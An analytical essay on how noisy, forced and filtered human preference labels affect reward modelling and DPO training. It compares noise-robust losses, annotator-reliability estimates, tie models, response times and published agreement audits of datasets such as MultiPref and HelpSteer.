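| Method | UltraFeedback 0% | 20% | 40% | Summaries 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 49.6 |
| Conservative DPO | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 | 59.4 | 56.6 | 49.4 |
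| Robust DPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 62.4 | 54.4 | 52.6 |
| ROPO | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 | 79.0 | 77.8 | 75.8 |

Robust DPO beat plain DPO only when 40% of labels were flipped. Liang and colleagues note that robust DPO tolerates noise only if ε equals the actual flip rate, which developers rarely know. Conservative DPO did worse than plain DPO throughout, although with Llama 2 7B it did better on summaries at a 40% flip rate, 43.0 to 35.2. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) also found that conservative DPO, with soft labels, scored about nine points below DPO at flip rates from 10% to 30%.

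Liang and colleagues take ROPO's 16-point lead on summaries with no added flips as a sign that the original labels are very noisy. But ROPO also trains on newly generated pairs, which could help even if every label were right. When no labels were flipped in their UltraFeedback breakdown, ROPO without the new pairs did slightly worse than DPO. With 40% of labels flipped, the new loss accounted for 3.7 points of the 5-point gain, although Liang and colleagues call the filtering the most effective part.

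### Estimating which labels are wrong

Using a single ε assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong. Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, calculated how much to smooth each label. If the true preference probability is $p$, the smoothing that minimises the expected squared error of one training update is $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.5 for an even split, 0.32 at $p=0.8$, 0.02 at $p=0.99$ and zero when the preference is certain. A developer who knew $p$ could train on it directly, so the practical difficulty is estimating $p$.

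Their method groups pairs by the model's confidence and counts how often labels contradict the model in each group. If labels contradict 20% of the predictions in a group, its pairs get a smoothing of 0.2. The fitted probabilities are still too close to 0.5, at 0.68 for a true 0.8, but the gap is smaller for clear pairs, at 0.98 for a true 0.99. GPT-4 preferred the resulting responses to DPO's for models with 7 and 15 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues made one pass over the data for the smaller model and two for the larger. On a second pass, the model has already been trained on the labels, so contradictions are likely to understate the error rate.

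*RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the mixture likelihood and gives each annotator a reliability, the chance that their label is right. It computes $w$ for every label, trains on $w$ as a soft label, and resets each annotator's reliability to the average $w$ of their labels. If an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 chooses A and the model gives A a 1% chance, $w$ is 0.08. In one example with a $w$ of 0.04, the prompt asked for a single category number. The chosen response gave the number and then rambled through a series of invented questions, while the rejected one stopped after a short explanation.

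By the formula above, $w$ stays higher than the model's own prediction as long as the annotator's reliability is above one half. Training on such a label therefore still moves the model towards the recorded preference, though very weakly. Cao and colleagues write that the training direction for these labels flips towards the true preference, but any reversal has to come from other pairs.

The estimated reliabilities provably converge on the true ones if the model's preference probabilities are already correct. A model that fits every label separately is far from meeting that condition, and each estimated reliability $w$ then approaches 1, as if nobody ever made mistakes.

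On AlpacaEval 2, an automated test of chatbot responses, the method raised Mistral 7B's length-corrected win rate from 28.5% with DPO to 35.5%. Label smoothing reached 29.7% and robust DPO 28.1%. The gain depended heavily on the starting reliability. A value of 0.9 gave 35.5%, but 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 each gave about 31%. These runs treated the whole dataset as the work of one annotator. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, the method beat DPO by 3.0 points with Mistral and 4.4 with Llama 3 8B. It assigned most annotators reliabilities near 1 and a minority much lower ones.

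Those low scores might belong to careless people or to careful people with unusual tastes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) has the same ambiguity, because it estimates reliabilities and a hidden "true preference" together from conflicting votes. It also notes that conflicts are especially common on controversial or subjective topics. Votes alone aren't enough to tell whether a conflict comes from error, from people who disagree, or from people who are undecided.

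Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, get outside information by showing users responses from two models of different quality. An attentive user should prefer the better model at a known rate, while a careless one picks at random. That rate has to come from elsewhere, such as a few dozen expert labels. If 60% of votes go to the better model, users could be fully attentive and prefer it 60% of the time, or they could be mostly careless but always prefer it when they pay attention. In a simulation with 400 users and 50 labels each, keeping the 80% who seemed most attentive raised DPO's win rate over the starting model from 63% to 67%. When the two models were identical, filtering didn't help. Even with different models, a careful user who likes the weaker model's style would look careless.

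Asking the same person again avoids that problem. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators on whether their answers stay the same over time, under different wording and in a different order. Annotators who score badly would get less weight, while someone who disagrees with the others but answers consistently would keep full weight.

### One error rate for every pair

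Even a perfectly accurate reliability score for each annotator leaves out how hard the pair is to judge. Cai and Li acknowledge that attention may lapse on long responses, and the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* criticises models that summarise an annotator in one number across all contexts. The evidence that errors are rarer on obvious pairs is mostly indirect, such as the retest in which choices of "slightly better" were especially unreliable. Still, people very likely make fewer errors when choosing between the answer "Paris" and garbled text than between two similar essays.

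Suppose annotators err 0.5% of the time on clear pairs and 30% on close ones. After one vote, the matching gaps are 5.29 and 0.85. Conservative DPO with ε = 0.1 sets both to 2.20, which is too small for the clear pair and too large for the close one. With the same ε, the other two losses can account for at most 90% agreement among similar labels, so the 99.5% agreement on clear pairs drives the gap to infinity.

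Some newer methods let the flip rate vary. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a network to estimate the rate from each pair's content and the relation between its two responses. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests its training method with simulated errors that are common when two options are close and rare when they are far apart. A flexible flip rate fits more patterns of error, but it also makes it easier to treat real disagreement as error, though most of it has other causes.

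A developer could instead measure how often labelers slip on pairs with known answers. About 300 checks with no mistakes would show that fewer than 1% of such labels are wrong. The result would apply only to obvious pairs, where using a constant ε in conservative DPO does the most harm.

On some pairs, wrong labels outnumber right ones. For example, most readers might choose a proof with a subtle mistake over a correct one, which would put the error rate ε above one half. Robust DPO and ROPO both assume that ε is below one half. If three readers all miss the mistake and choose the flawed proof, a developer who assumes independent errors at a rate of 10% will calculate a probability of 0.999 that the flawed proof is better.

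## The label as a graded judgement forced into two options

An annotator can record a choice correctly and still leave a misleading label, because a form with only two boxes doesn't record how strong the preference is. Suppose 100 people compare two equally accurate answers, and all slightly prefer A because its formatting is tidier. The preference probability $p$ is 1. Now suppose another 100 people compare a correct answer with one that contains a serious mistake. Ninety strongly prefer the correct answer, and ten click the wrong box, so $p$ is 0.9.

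Under the Bradley-Terry model, the correctness pair has a reward gap of 2.20 and the tidiness pair has an infinite one. The tidiness gap is still larger if the labels are softened. With a uniform prior, the gaps are 2.11 for correctness and 4.62 for tidiness. In this model, the preference that people express more consistently counts as the stronger one.

### Consistency in place of strength

According to Sun and colleagues, the Bradley-Terry model requires that each response have a fixed true value, which each annotator perceives with a personal bias, and that the annotator pick whichever response looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases on the two responses must follow a standard logistic distribution, with the same spread for every pair of responses.

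Because of the last condition, the fitted gap can be large when judgements are consistent, even if the preference is weak. If A is better by an amount $d$, and the biases on that pair are $s$ times as spread out as the model assumes, then $p=\sigma(d/s)$ and the fitted gap is $d/s$. If tidiness is worth 0.2 and everyone notices it equally, so that $s$ is 0.02, the fitted gap is 10. If correctness is worth 5 but some readers miss the mistake, so that $s$ is 2.27, the fitted gap is only 2.2.

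*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates the same objection by comparing a spelling error with dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would choose the response without the spelling error and the response with the safe advice, so Bradley-Terry treats the two improvements as equally important.

The strength of a preference matters because a model can't always improve on every prompt. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one candidate model removes a critical medical error, which is worth 100, and another polishes the wording on two other prompts, which is worth 0.2 each. The second model wins on two prompts out of three. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm that uses only choices can always pick the best available model. They also followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run and found that 27% had a higher loss than at the start. They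 interpret this as the algorithm making trade-offs without information about what matters more, although ordinary overfitting could cause some of it.

The strength of a preference can matter on a single prompt too. *ResponseRank* gives the example of choosing between a risky action that usually turns out well but is occasionally disastrous and a safe action with mediocre results. Someone who only slightly prefers the good outcome to the mediocre one should choose the safe action, but the risk might be worth taking for someone who strongly prefers the good outcome.

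### What forced votes leave undetermined

A forced choice also hides the people who had no preference to strengthen or weaken. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much it hides. They give each annotator an underlying response of +1 for preferring A, −1 for preferring B, or 0 for anything else, such as a tie, a refusal or an inability to compare. Three quantities then describe a pair:

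- **μ**, the aggregate preference, is the average response.
- **τ**, the persistent disagreement, is the variance between people, taking each person's own average response if they answered many times.
- **α**, the non-binary mass, is the share of responses that are 0.

A form with two boxes turns every 0 into a vote. Saravanan and colleagues assume that the annotator tosses a fair coin, which gives the votes their best chance of being informative. Anonymous votes then determine μ, which equals $2p-1$, and nothing else. The other two quantities can take any non-negative values that satisfy

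$$\alpha\le 1-|\mu|,\qquad \tau\le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$$

With an 80/20 split, μ is 0.6, so up to 40% of responses could be hidden ties. All four populations below produce that split, and in each, two different people disagree 32% of the time.

| Population | τ | α | Same person, asked twice, disagrees | Would tick "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers, preferring A 80% of the time and B 20% | 0 | 0 | 32% | 0% |
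| 80% always prefer A and 20% always prefer B | 0.64 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 60% always prefer A and 40% never have a preference | 0.24 | 0.4 | 20% | 40% |
| Everyone prefers A 60% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 0 | 0.4 | 32% | 40% |

In the last two populations, a fifth of the votes go to B even though nobody ever prefers it.

A developer can recover τ by asking annotators the same question more than once. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves, is exactly τ/2. Letting annotators abstain recovers α. A developer needs both methods because wavering and universal indifference give the same result on repeat questions (32%), and an abstain option doesn't distinguish a divided population from a wavering one.

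Doing this for a single pair takes many answers. In their simulation, Saravanan and colleagues sort pairs by whether a developer should average out noise, personalise, or ask more questions. To guarantee with 95% confidence that one pair is sorted correctly, they would need, in the worst case, about 570 answers with an abstain option, 9,100 repeated questions and 36,000 ordinary votes. The simulation itself used 512 ordinary votes per pair and at most 64 of each other kind, but no preference dataset has nearly that many answers per pair. A developer can more realistically estimate the average τ over a whole dataset, which takes only two annotators per pair, one of whom answers twice.

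If the whole population votes for A, μ is 1, and the bounds imply that α and τ are both zero. Everyone then prefers A every time, and there are no hidden ties. This conclusion requires votes from the whole population. Even after 59 matching votes, which put $p$ at 0.95 or more by the usual standard, α could still be 0.10 or τ could be 0.19.

A unanimous label also doesn't measure how strongly annotators prefer the chosen answer. An annotator who slightly prefers the tidier answer contributes +1, the same as one who would be appalled by the alternative.

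### Ties that all break the same way

The argument that unanimity rules out hidden ties assumes that people who can't decide between two answers pick one at random, with equal odds. They probably don't. They may pick the longer answer, or the one on the left, and if they share the habit, their votes will agree.

Saravanan and colleagues cover this in an appendix. Let λ be the probability that a response of 0 becomes a vote for A, and let $c=2\lambda-1$. The votes then reveal only

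$$\mu+c\,\alpha$$

If a fair coin decides ties, $c$ is 0 and the ties drop out. If every tie goes to A, $c$ is 1 and the votes measure μ + α. A unanimous vote for A then gives μ + α = 1, which fits a population where everyone prefers A (μ = 1, α = 0) and one where nobody has a preference (μ = 0, α = 1) equally well.

In the necklace question, one answer is much longer than the other. If annotators have no view but assume that a longer answer took more effort, they will all vote for the longer one. The training target is then 1, and the model learns to predict that people prefer longer answers.

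A population of annotators who all see two answers as tied can be unanimous only if the tie-breaking cue never fails. If they choose the longer answer 90% of the time, $p=0.9$. But three such annotators all choose the longer answer 73% of the time, so a small sample is often unanimous even when the population isn't.

Asking the same question again doesn't expose the problem, because someone who always breaks ties by length will give the same answer next week. A developer would have to offer an abstain option, or change the cue and see whether the votes change too, for instance by trimming the longer answer without removing any content.

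One abstain button may not be enough either. Saravanan and colleagues show that a single button gives only the total of ties and incomparable pairs, while two buttons give each separately. The distinction affects training because a gap of zero is the right target when two answers are equally good, but there may be no right target when the annotator couldn't compare them. Christiano and colleagues' interface for comparing clips let annotators distinguish the two cases.

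### Annotators without an opinion

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the paper that proposes scoring annotators on consistency, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked in two datasets for evidence that annotators often answer without a preference. They start from survey research, where Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call answers with no opinion behind them non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant.

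In PRISM, participants talk to chatbots and score the replies on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues searched for cases where one person scored an identical exchange with the same model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases, with an average difference of 35 points, and read each one to classify it.

| Classification | Cases | Average difference | Example |
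|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 | A polite reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 | A reply agreeing that insurrection leaders can't be good people, scored 63 and 85 |

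The 57% in the top row is a share of the inconsistent scores, not of all scores. Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases with large differences, and acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. The classification is also partly circular. They support their scheme by pointing out that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were classified as non-attitudes, but generic content was one of their reasons for classifying a case that way.

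PluriHarms asks people to rate how harmful a prompt is, from 0 to 100. It has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings on seven pairs of similar ones. They judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. Across 281 comparisons on those three pairs, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

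Large differences were most common for the reactor pair, at 24.2%, compared with 5.0% for two questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. The reactor pair was also the only one of the three whose average rating shifted noticeably, from 79.6 to 64.7. The wording may have caused this, as Ghafouri and colleagues think, or annotators may have seen a real difference between the requests. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

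In each of the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. In 7.9% of cases, annotators rated that prompt less harmful than its partner by more than 15 points.

They report that removing the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm judgement on 18.6% of prompts. An appendix instead gives counts from a simulation that drew five annotators at random for each prompt. The majority flipped on 17 prompts when all five came from the more consistent half of annotators, and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half.

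Here, though, "inconsistent" refers to variation within a theme. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random groups of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones will vary much more within the theme than someone who rates every privacy prompt at 95.

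The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent ratings tend to be more permissive. It seems at least as likely that the consistency measure partly selects strict raters. Removing the less consistent half would then flip judgements by removing lenient people, whether or not their opinions were stable. The repeated greetings are much cleaner evidence, although there are far fewer of them.

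None of these are pairwise choices. A person who scores a greeting at 10 one day and 100 another may just be using the scale differently, and might still choose it over a rude reply every time. Comparing two responses side by side removes that kind of drift. But if two responses are nearly equal, a small change in the person's opinion of either one can reverse the choice. People did reverse some of their choices in the small retest of chatbot comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons rest on stable preferences, especially those between clearly better and worse responses.

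The most serious of the objections that Ghafouri and colleagues answer is that existing models already cover all this. If someone picks A in 75% of contexts, $p$ is 0.75, and a developer can train on that. They agree that this is often the right treatment for constructed preferences. But they reply that the same 75% could come from people with no preference, or from a feature such as wording that the model shouldn't learn, and that adding parameters to a noise model doesn't reveal which. The same reply applies to the hope that inconsistencies average out over a large dataset, since random ones do but a habit that annotators share does not.

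Another objection is that the annotators weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on content and wording. I find this less persuasive for the greetings, since people surely pay the least attention to the least important exchanges.

They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They leave open whether filtering annotators in this way would improve a reward model, and how far the problem extends beyond these datasets.

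### Adding a third outcome to the model

Some developers do let annotators declare a tie, and Bradley-Terry has extensions that can use the answer. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that people can't perceive a difference smaller than some threshold θ. With a reward gap of $g$ in favour of A,

$$P(\text{A wins})=\sigma(g-\theta),\qquad P(\text{B wins})=\sigma(-g-\theta)$$

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, set θ to log 3, so that equal responses tie half the time. At a gap of 2.20, A then wins 75% of the time, B wins 4%, and 21% are ties. They also test the Davidson model, which makes ties proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. *TODO* (2024), another method for training on three-way labels, builds on the Rao-Kupper form too.

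Chen and colleagues also found that a model trained only on clear preferences can become confident about close calls. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. After DPO training on clear pairs alone, the model gave most unseen tied pairs a preference probability near 0 or 1. At β = 0.1, the reward gaps for these tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2. Training on both kinds of pair with the Rao-Kupper model reduced this to 1.3.

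These ties come from an automatic metric, so they aren't evidence about human indifference. But they suggest that if developers discard close comparisons before training, as Meta's Llama 3 team did, the trained model will still favor one response over the other in such pairs.

A tie-aware model needs data that includes ties. The Rao-Kupper loss for a win is $-\log\sigma(g-\theta)$, which pushes the gap up more strongly than the ordinary loss does, with a gradient of 0.75 instead of 0.5 when the gap is zero. Without ties to counteract this, the loss makes overconfidence worse. The model also doesn't separate how strongly people prefer a response from how consistently they prefer it. If all 100 people notice the tidier formatting and slightly prefer it, none of them will declare a tie.

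### Response times

Developers can also record how long each choice took. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that this costs almost nothing and doesn't interrupt the annotator. The idea comes from psychology research, which has found that people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger.

The usual account is the drift-diffusion model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version in which evidence starts at zero and drifts towards A at a speed equal to the reward gap $g$, with random fluctuations on the way. The person chooses A when the evidence reaches ½ and B when it reaches −½. The probability of choosing A works out as $\sigma(g)$, exactly as in Bradley-Terry, and the average time is

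$$\frac{\tanh(g/2)}{2g}$$

If a vote for A counts as ½ and a vote for B as −½, the average vote divided by the average time equals $g$. The calculation still works when every vote agrees.

| Reward gap | $p$ | Chance that ten annotators all choose A | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.20 | 0.9 | 35% | 0.18 |
| 4.60 | 0.99 | 90% | 0.11 |
| 9.21 | 0.9999 | 99.9% | 0.05 |

Ten votes can barely distinguish a gap of 4.60 from one of 9.21, but the average response time is half as long at the larger gap. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise finds that response times add information to choices when preferences are strong. Response times might therefore help most with unanimous labels.

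But people also take longer when they read slowly or have more to read. *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within a group, such as choices by the same annotator, and uses only their order. It trains the reward model to give quicker choices larger gaps in reward. In an experiment with simulated response times, it matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Its language-model experiment used agreement between annotators as the measure of strength instead, and the tidiness example calls into question the assumption that agreement reflects strength.

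Real response times could also be misleading in that example. People can see tidy formatting at a glance, but finding a serious mistake takes careful reading. A reader might then infer from the times that people care more about formatting, even if each person's times were compared only with their own.

### Asking how much better

Developers can instead ask annotators how strong their preference is, as Meta and NVIDIA have done, but an answer like "slightly better" still needs a number before it can be used in training. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response, so that developers can use 0.75 as a soft label. They assume that individual answers average out to the true share of the population, much as the average of 787 guesses at a country fair was one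 pound off the weight of an ox.

This gives the label a clear meaning, but it now measures consensus rather than strength of preference. An annotator who slightly prefers the tidier answer, and expects everyone else to do the same, should no longer tick "slightly better". If all 100 people ignore the definition and report how strongly they prefer A, the average label is 0.75, although the share who prefer A is 1.

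To measure the strength of preferences, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, for more than 25,000 pairs. In one pair with a high value, 6.34, a full answer about data structures replaced a reply consisting of a spreadsheet error. In another with a low value, 0.13, both replies explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was more formal. The payments were hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum rescaled each labeler's answers so that people who named large sums didn't dominate.

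They offer two pieces of evidence that choices alone miss this information. First, the stated values cluster more tightly around the middle than a logistic distribution would, which they take as evidence against Bradley-Terry. That evidence is weak, because Bradley-Terry assumes a logistic spread of opinion about each pair, and these values come from thousands of different pairs. Second, a model trained on the stated values predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. Part of that advantage may come from scale, since training on choices does not fit reward gaps to amounts of money.

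Still, the labelers reported that the question added only about 6% to 10% to the time each comparison took, far less than a second annotator's vote would add.

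## Agreement produced by selection, instructions and filtering

A second annotator's vote costs more than an extra question, but it directly tests whether another person would make the same choice. Published results vary widely. One audit found that annotators backed opposite responses on 39% of pairs. In another, an annotator whose vote the researchers had withheld agreed with the others at least 96% of the time. The two figures measure somewhat different things, and the second audit also used votes from which the dataset's creators had already removed most of the disagreement.

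### How often annotators choose opposite responses

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They count a pair as diverging if annotators chose opposite responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. If two annotators find A slightly better and two find B slightly better, the pair doesn't count as diverging.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
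|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted Cohen's κ | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Cohen's κ compares how much annotators disagree with how much they would disagree by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The weighted version squares the distance between two answers, so opposite strong preferences count most. MultiPref's weighted κ of 0.268 means that its squared disagreements are 73% as large as chance would make them. For HelpSteer2 the figure is 61%.

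If MultiPref had only one vote per pair, nearly all of the diverging pairs would have a unanimous label, except those the single annotator called a tie. A second annotator, chosen at random from the other three, would contradict the first half the time when the four votes split three to one, and two times in three when they split two to two.

HelpSteer2's lower figure may reflect how preferences were measured rather than more similar tastes among its annotators. The annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred a preference from the difference. Two responses can both earn a 3 even if the annotator likes one better. The same annotators also compared the responses directly, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* reports that 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had a preferred response.

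Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset to find out why people disagreed, and sorted the causes into ten categories. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% | The two necklace answers |
| Format | 20% | 32% | A list or headed sections on two styles of hot pot |
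| Unclear task | 20% | 22% | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command prompt |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% | Answers about an algorithm in number theory |
| Safety | 16% | 0% | Whether to advise on physically disciplining a pet |
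| Limits of the model | 4% | 4% | One response declines to work out a garbled sum |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government |
| Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% | Two replies that reject a prejudiced question |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes. This is evidence against treating every dissenting vote as noise, but it is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers inferred the causes from the text and did not ask the annotators. When three of the researchers labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately on the full set of causes, with a κ of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. The text also can't reveal a misclick, so if an annotator misclicks on a pair where one answer is much longer, the disagreement looks like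 a difference of taste about length.

### How NVIDIA's filter removes dissent

Zhang and colleagues deliberately used all the votes, because the public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement. NVIDIA also filtered the direct comparisons in HelpSteer2-Preference and its successor, HelpSteer3-Preference. Three to five annotators score each pair from −3 to 3, with no zero and with negative scores favouring response 1. The averaging described earlier is the last step of the filter:

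1. Keep the three scores that are closest together.
2. Drop the pair if those three scores differ by more than 2.
3. Average the three scores, round the result, and leave zeros out of reward-model training.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* gives the example of a pair with scores of −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three are −1, 2 and 3, which differ by up to 4, so NVIDIA drops the pair. With five scores of −3, −1, 1, 2 and 2, the closest three are 1, 2 and 2, which average 1.67 and round to 2. Two of the five annotators preferred response 1, but the three scores kept all favour response 2.

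In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the steps raised measured agreement (κ) from 0.489 for the raw scores to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the third. The second step dropped 10% of pairs and the third dropped 22% of the rest, leaving about 70%.

Opposite votes can remain after the second step only if they are −1 and 1, since any others differ by at least 3. A split among the three remaining votes must be −1, −1 and 1, or −1, 1 and 1. Either split rounds to zero, so the third step removes the pair. Every label that NVIDIA uses to train a reward model is therefore unanimous by construction, and the number of three-to-zero votes in the training data doesn't measure how often people agree.

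NVIDIA filters its preference data to avoid pairs where annotators' scores don't give a confident estimate of the true preference, according to *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Wang and colleagues add that widely spread scores suggest the task is too subjective or that annotators missed something important. They report a κ of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which they credit partly to the filter and partly to strict recruitment and the removal of under-performing annotators.

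### An audit of votes that had already passed the filter

The audit with the very high agreement rates used HelpSteer3. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested whether stronger preferences predict more agreement. They withheld one annotator's vote, kept the case if all the remaining annotators favoured the same response, and averaged the strength of the remaining votes. They then checked whether the withheld vote favoured that response too. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, shows what the same audit would find if three annotators per pair had clicked at random and NVIDIA had then filtered their votes.

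| Average strength of the other votes | Withheld votes | Agreement | Agreement from random clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% | 90% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% | 100% |

Khorasani and colleagues worked from the released files. According to NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, the dataset's catalogue page, these files contain individual preferences from up to three annotators per pair, although three to five people judged each pair. The audit's counts confirm that it used three votes per pair. The researchers withheld one vote at a time and counted a case when the other two agreed. A unanimous pair therefore supplies three cases, and a pair split two to one supplies only one, in which the dissenting vote is withheld. The audit drew 7,165 cases from 2,467 pairs, which requires 2,349 unanimous pairs and 118 split ones. The withheld vote should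 then disagree with the other two in 118 cases, and 118 out of 3,236 is 3.65%, which matches the shortfall in the top row.

To see why the other rows reach 100%, suppose the two remaining votes both favour response 2. The filter keeps the pair only if all three scores are within 2 points of each other.

| Other two votes | Average | Withheld votes that the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | −1, 1, 2, 3 |
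| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The withheld annotator can disagree only when the other two both chose "slightly better". In all other cases, the filter would have changed or deleted a dissenting vote before the audit began. This point appears in neither paper, but it follows from NVIDIA's filter and the audit's design.

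The same table gives the figures for random clicking. In the weakest group, the other two votes can be 1 and 1, in which case the withheld vote can take four values, or 1 and 2 in either order, in which case it can take three. One of those ten combinations is a disagreement, so agreement is 90%. Without the filter, agreement would be 50% in every row.

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger preferences predict more reproducible choices, at least where the remaining annotators agree. They rightly warn that the 100% figures don't imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3. But even their narrower conclusion doesn't follow, because random clicks would produce a 10-point gap between weak and strong preferences, and their gap was 3.65 points. Stronger preferences may well be more reproducible, but testing this requires unfiltered votes, such as those Zhang and colleagues released for HelpSteer2.

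The real annotators did better than chance. The average strength in the weakest group was 1.229, which implies that about 1,750 of its cases had two other votes of "slightly better". The withheld annotator disagreed in 6.7% of those cases, compared with 25% for random clicks. This comparison somewhat overstates the annotators' performance, because on pairs with four or five votes the filter discards the outliers first.

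### Instructions and training that create agreement

Developers can also create agreement before anyone votes. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, which all judged the same 200 Twitter posts. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another received detailed guidelines and said whether it met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the second question with only a short definition.

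| Group | Agreement between two annotators | Fleiss' κ | Three annotators all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 | 61% |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 | 91% |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 | 59% |

Fleiss' κ measures agreement beyond chance among more than two annotators. The last column follows from the first. When three yes-or-no votes are split, two of the three pairs of annotators disagree, so the share of split votes is 1.5 times the rate at which two annotators disagree.

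With three annotators per post, the detailed guidelines would have raised the share of unanimous labels from 61% to 91%. Both groups labeled the same posts and annotators were assigned at random, so the guidelines very likely caused the difference. They gave annotators the same rule to apply, but nothing suggests that they made annotators feel the same way about the posts. The control group's short definition wasn't enough to produce this level of agreement. The task was yes-or-no classification, and instructions may have less effect on preferences between chatbot responses.

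Röttger and colleagues recommend that dataset creators decide whether they want annotators' own views or one view applied consistently, and then write the instructions to match. Preference datasets often mix the two. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked annotators which response was better, but also told them to penalise replies in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments. If three programmers all choose the program with more comments, they may be reporting their own preference or following the guidelines.

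The company that manages the annotators may also matter. Scale AI supplied HelpSteer3's annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and their combined scores cluster around −2 and 2. A company called Translated supplied the annotators for prompts in other languages, and their scores cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI might have trained people, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. The first explanation can't fully explain the difference, because Scale AI also collected HelpSteer2-Preference, where the scores cluster around zero. If training does push annotators' scores from 1 to 2, though, opposite votes lie further apart, so the filter removes more split pairs and the remaining pairs show more agreement.

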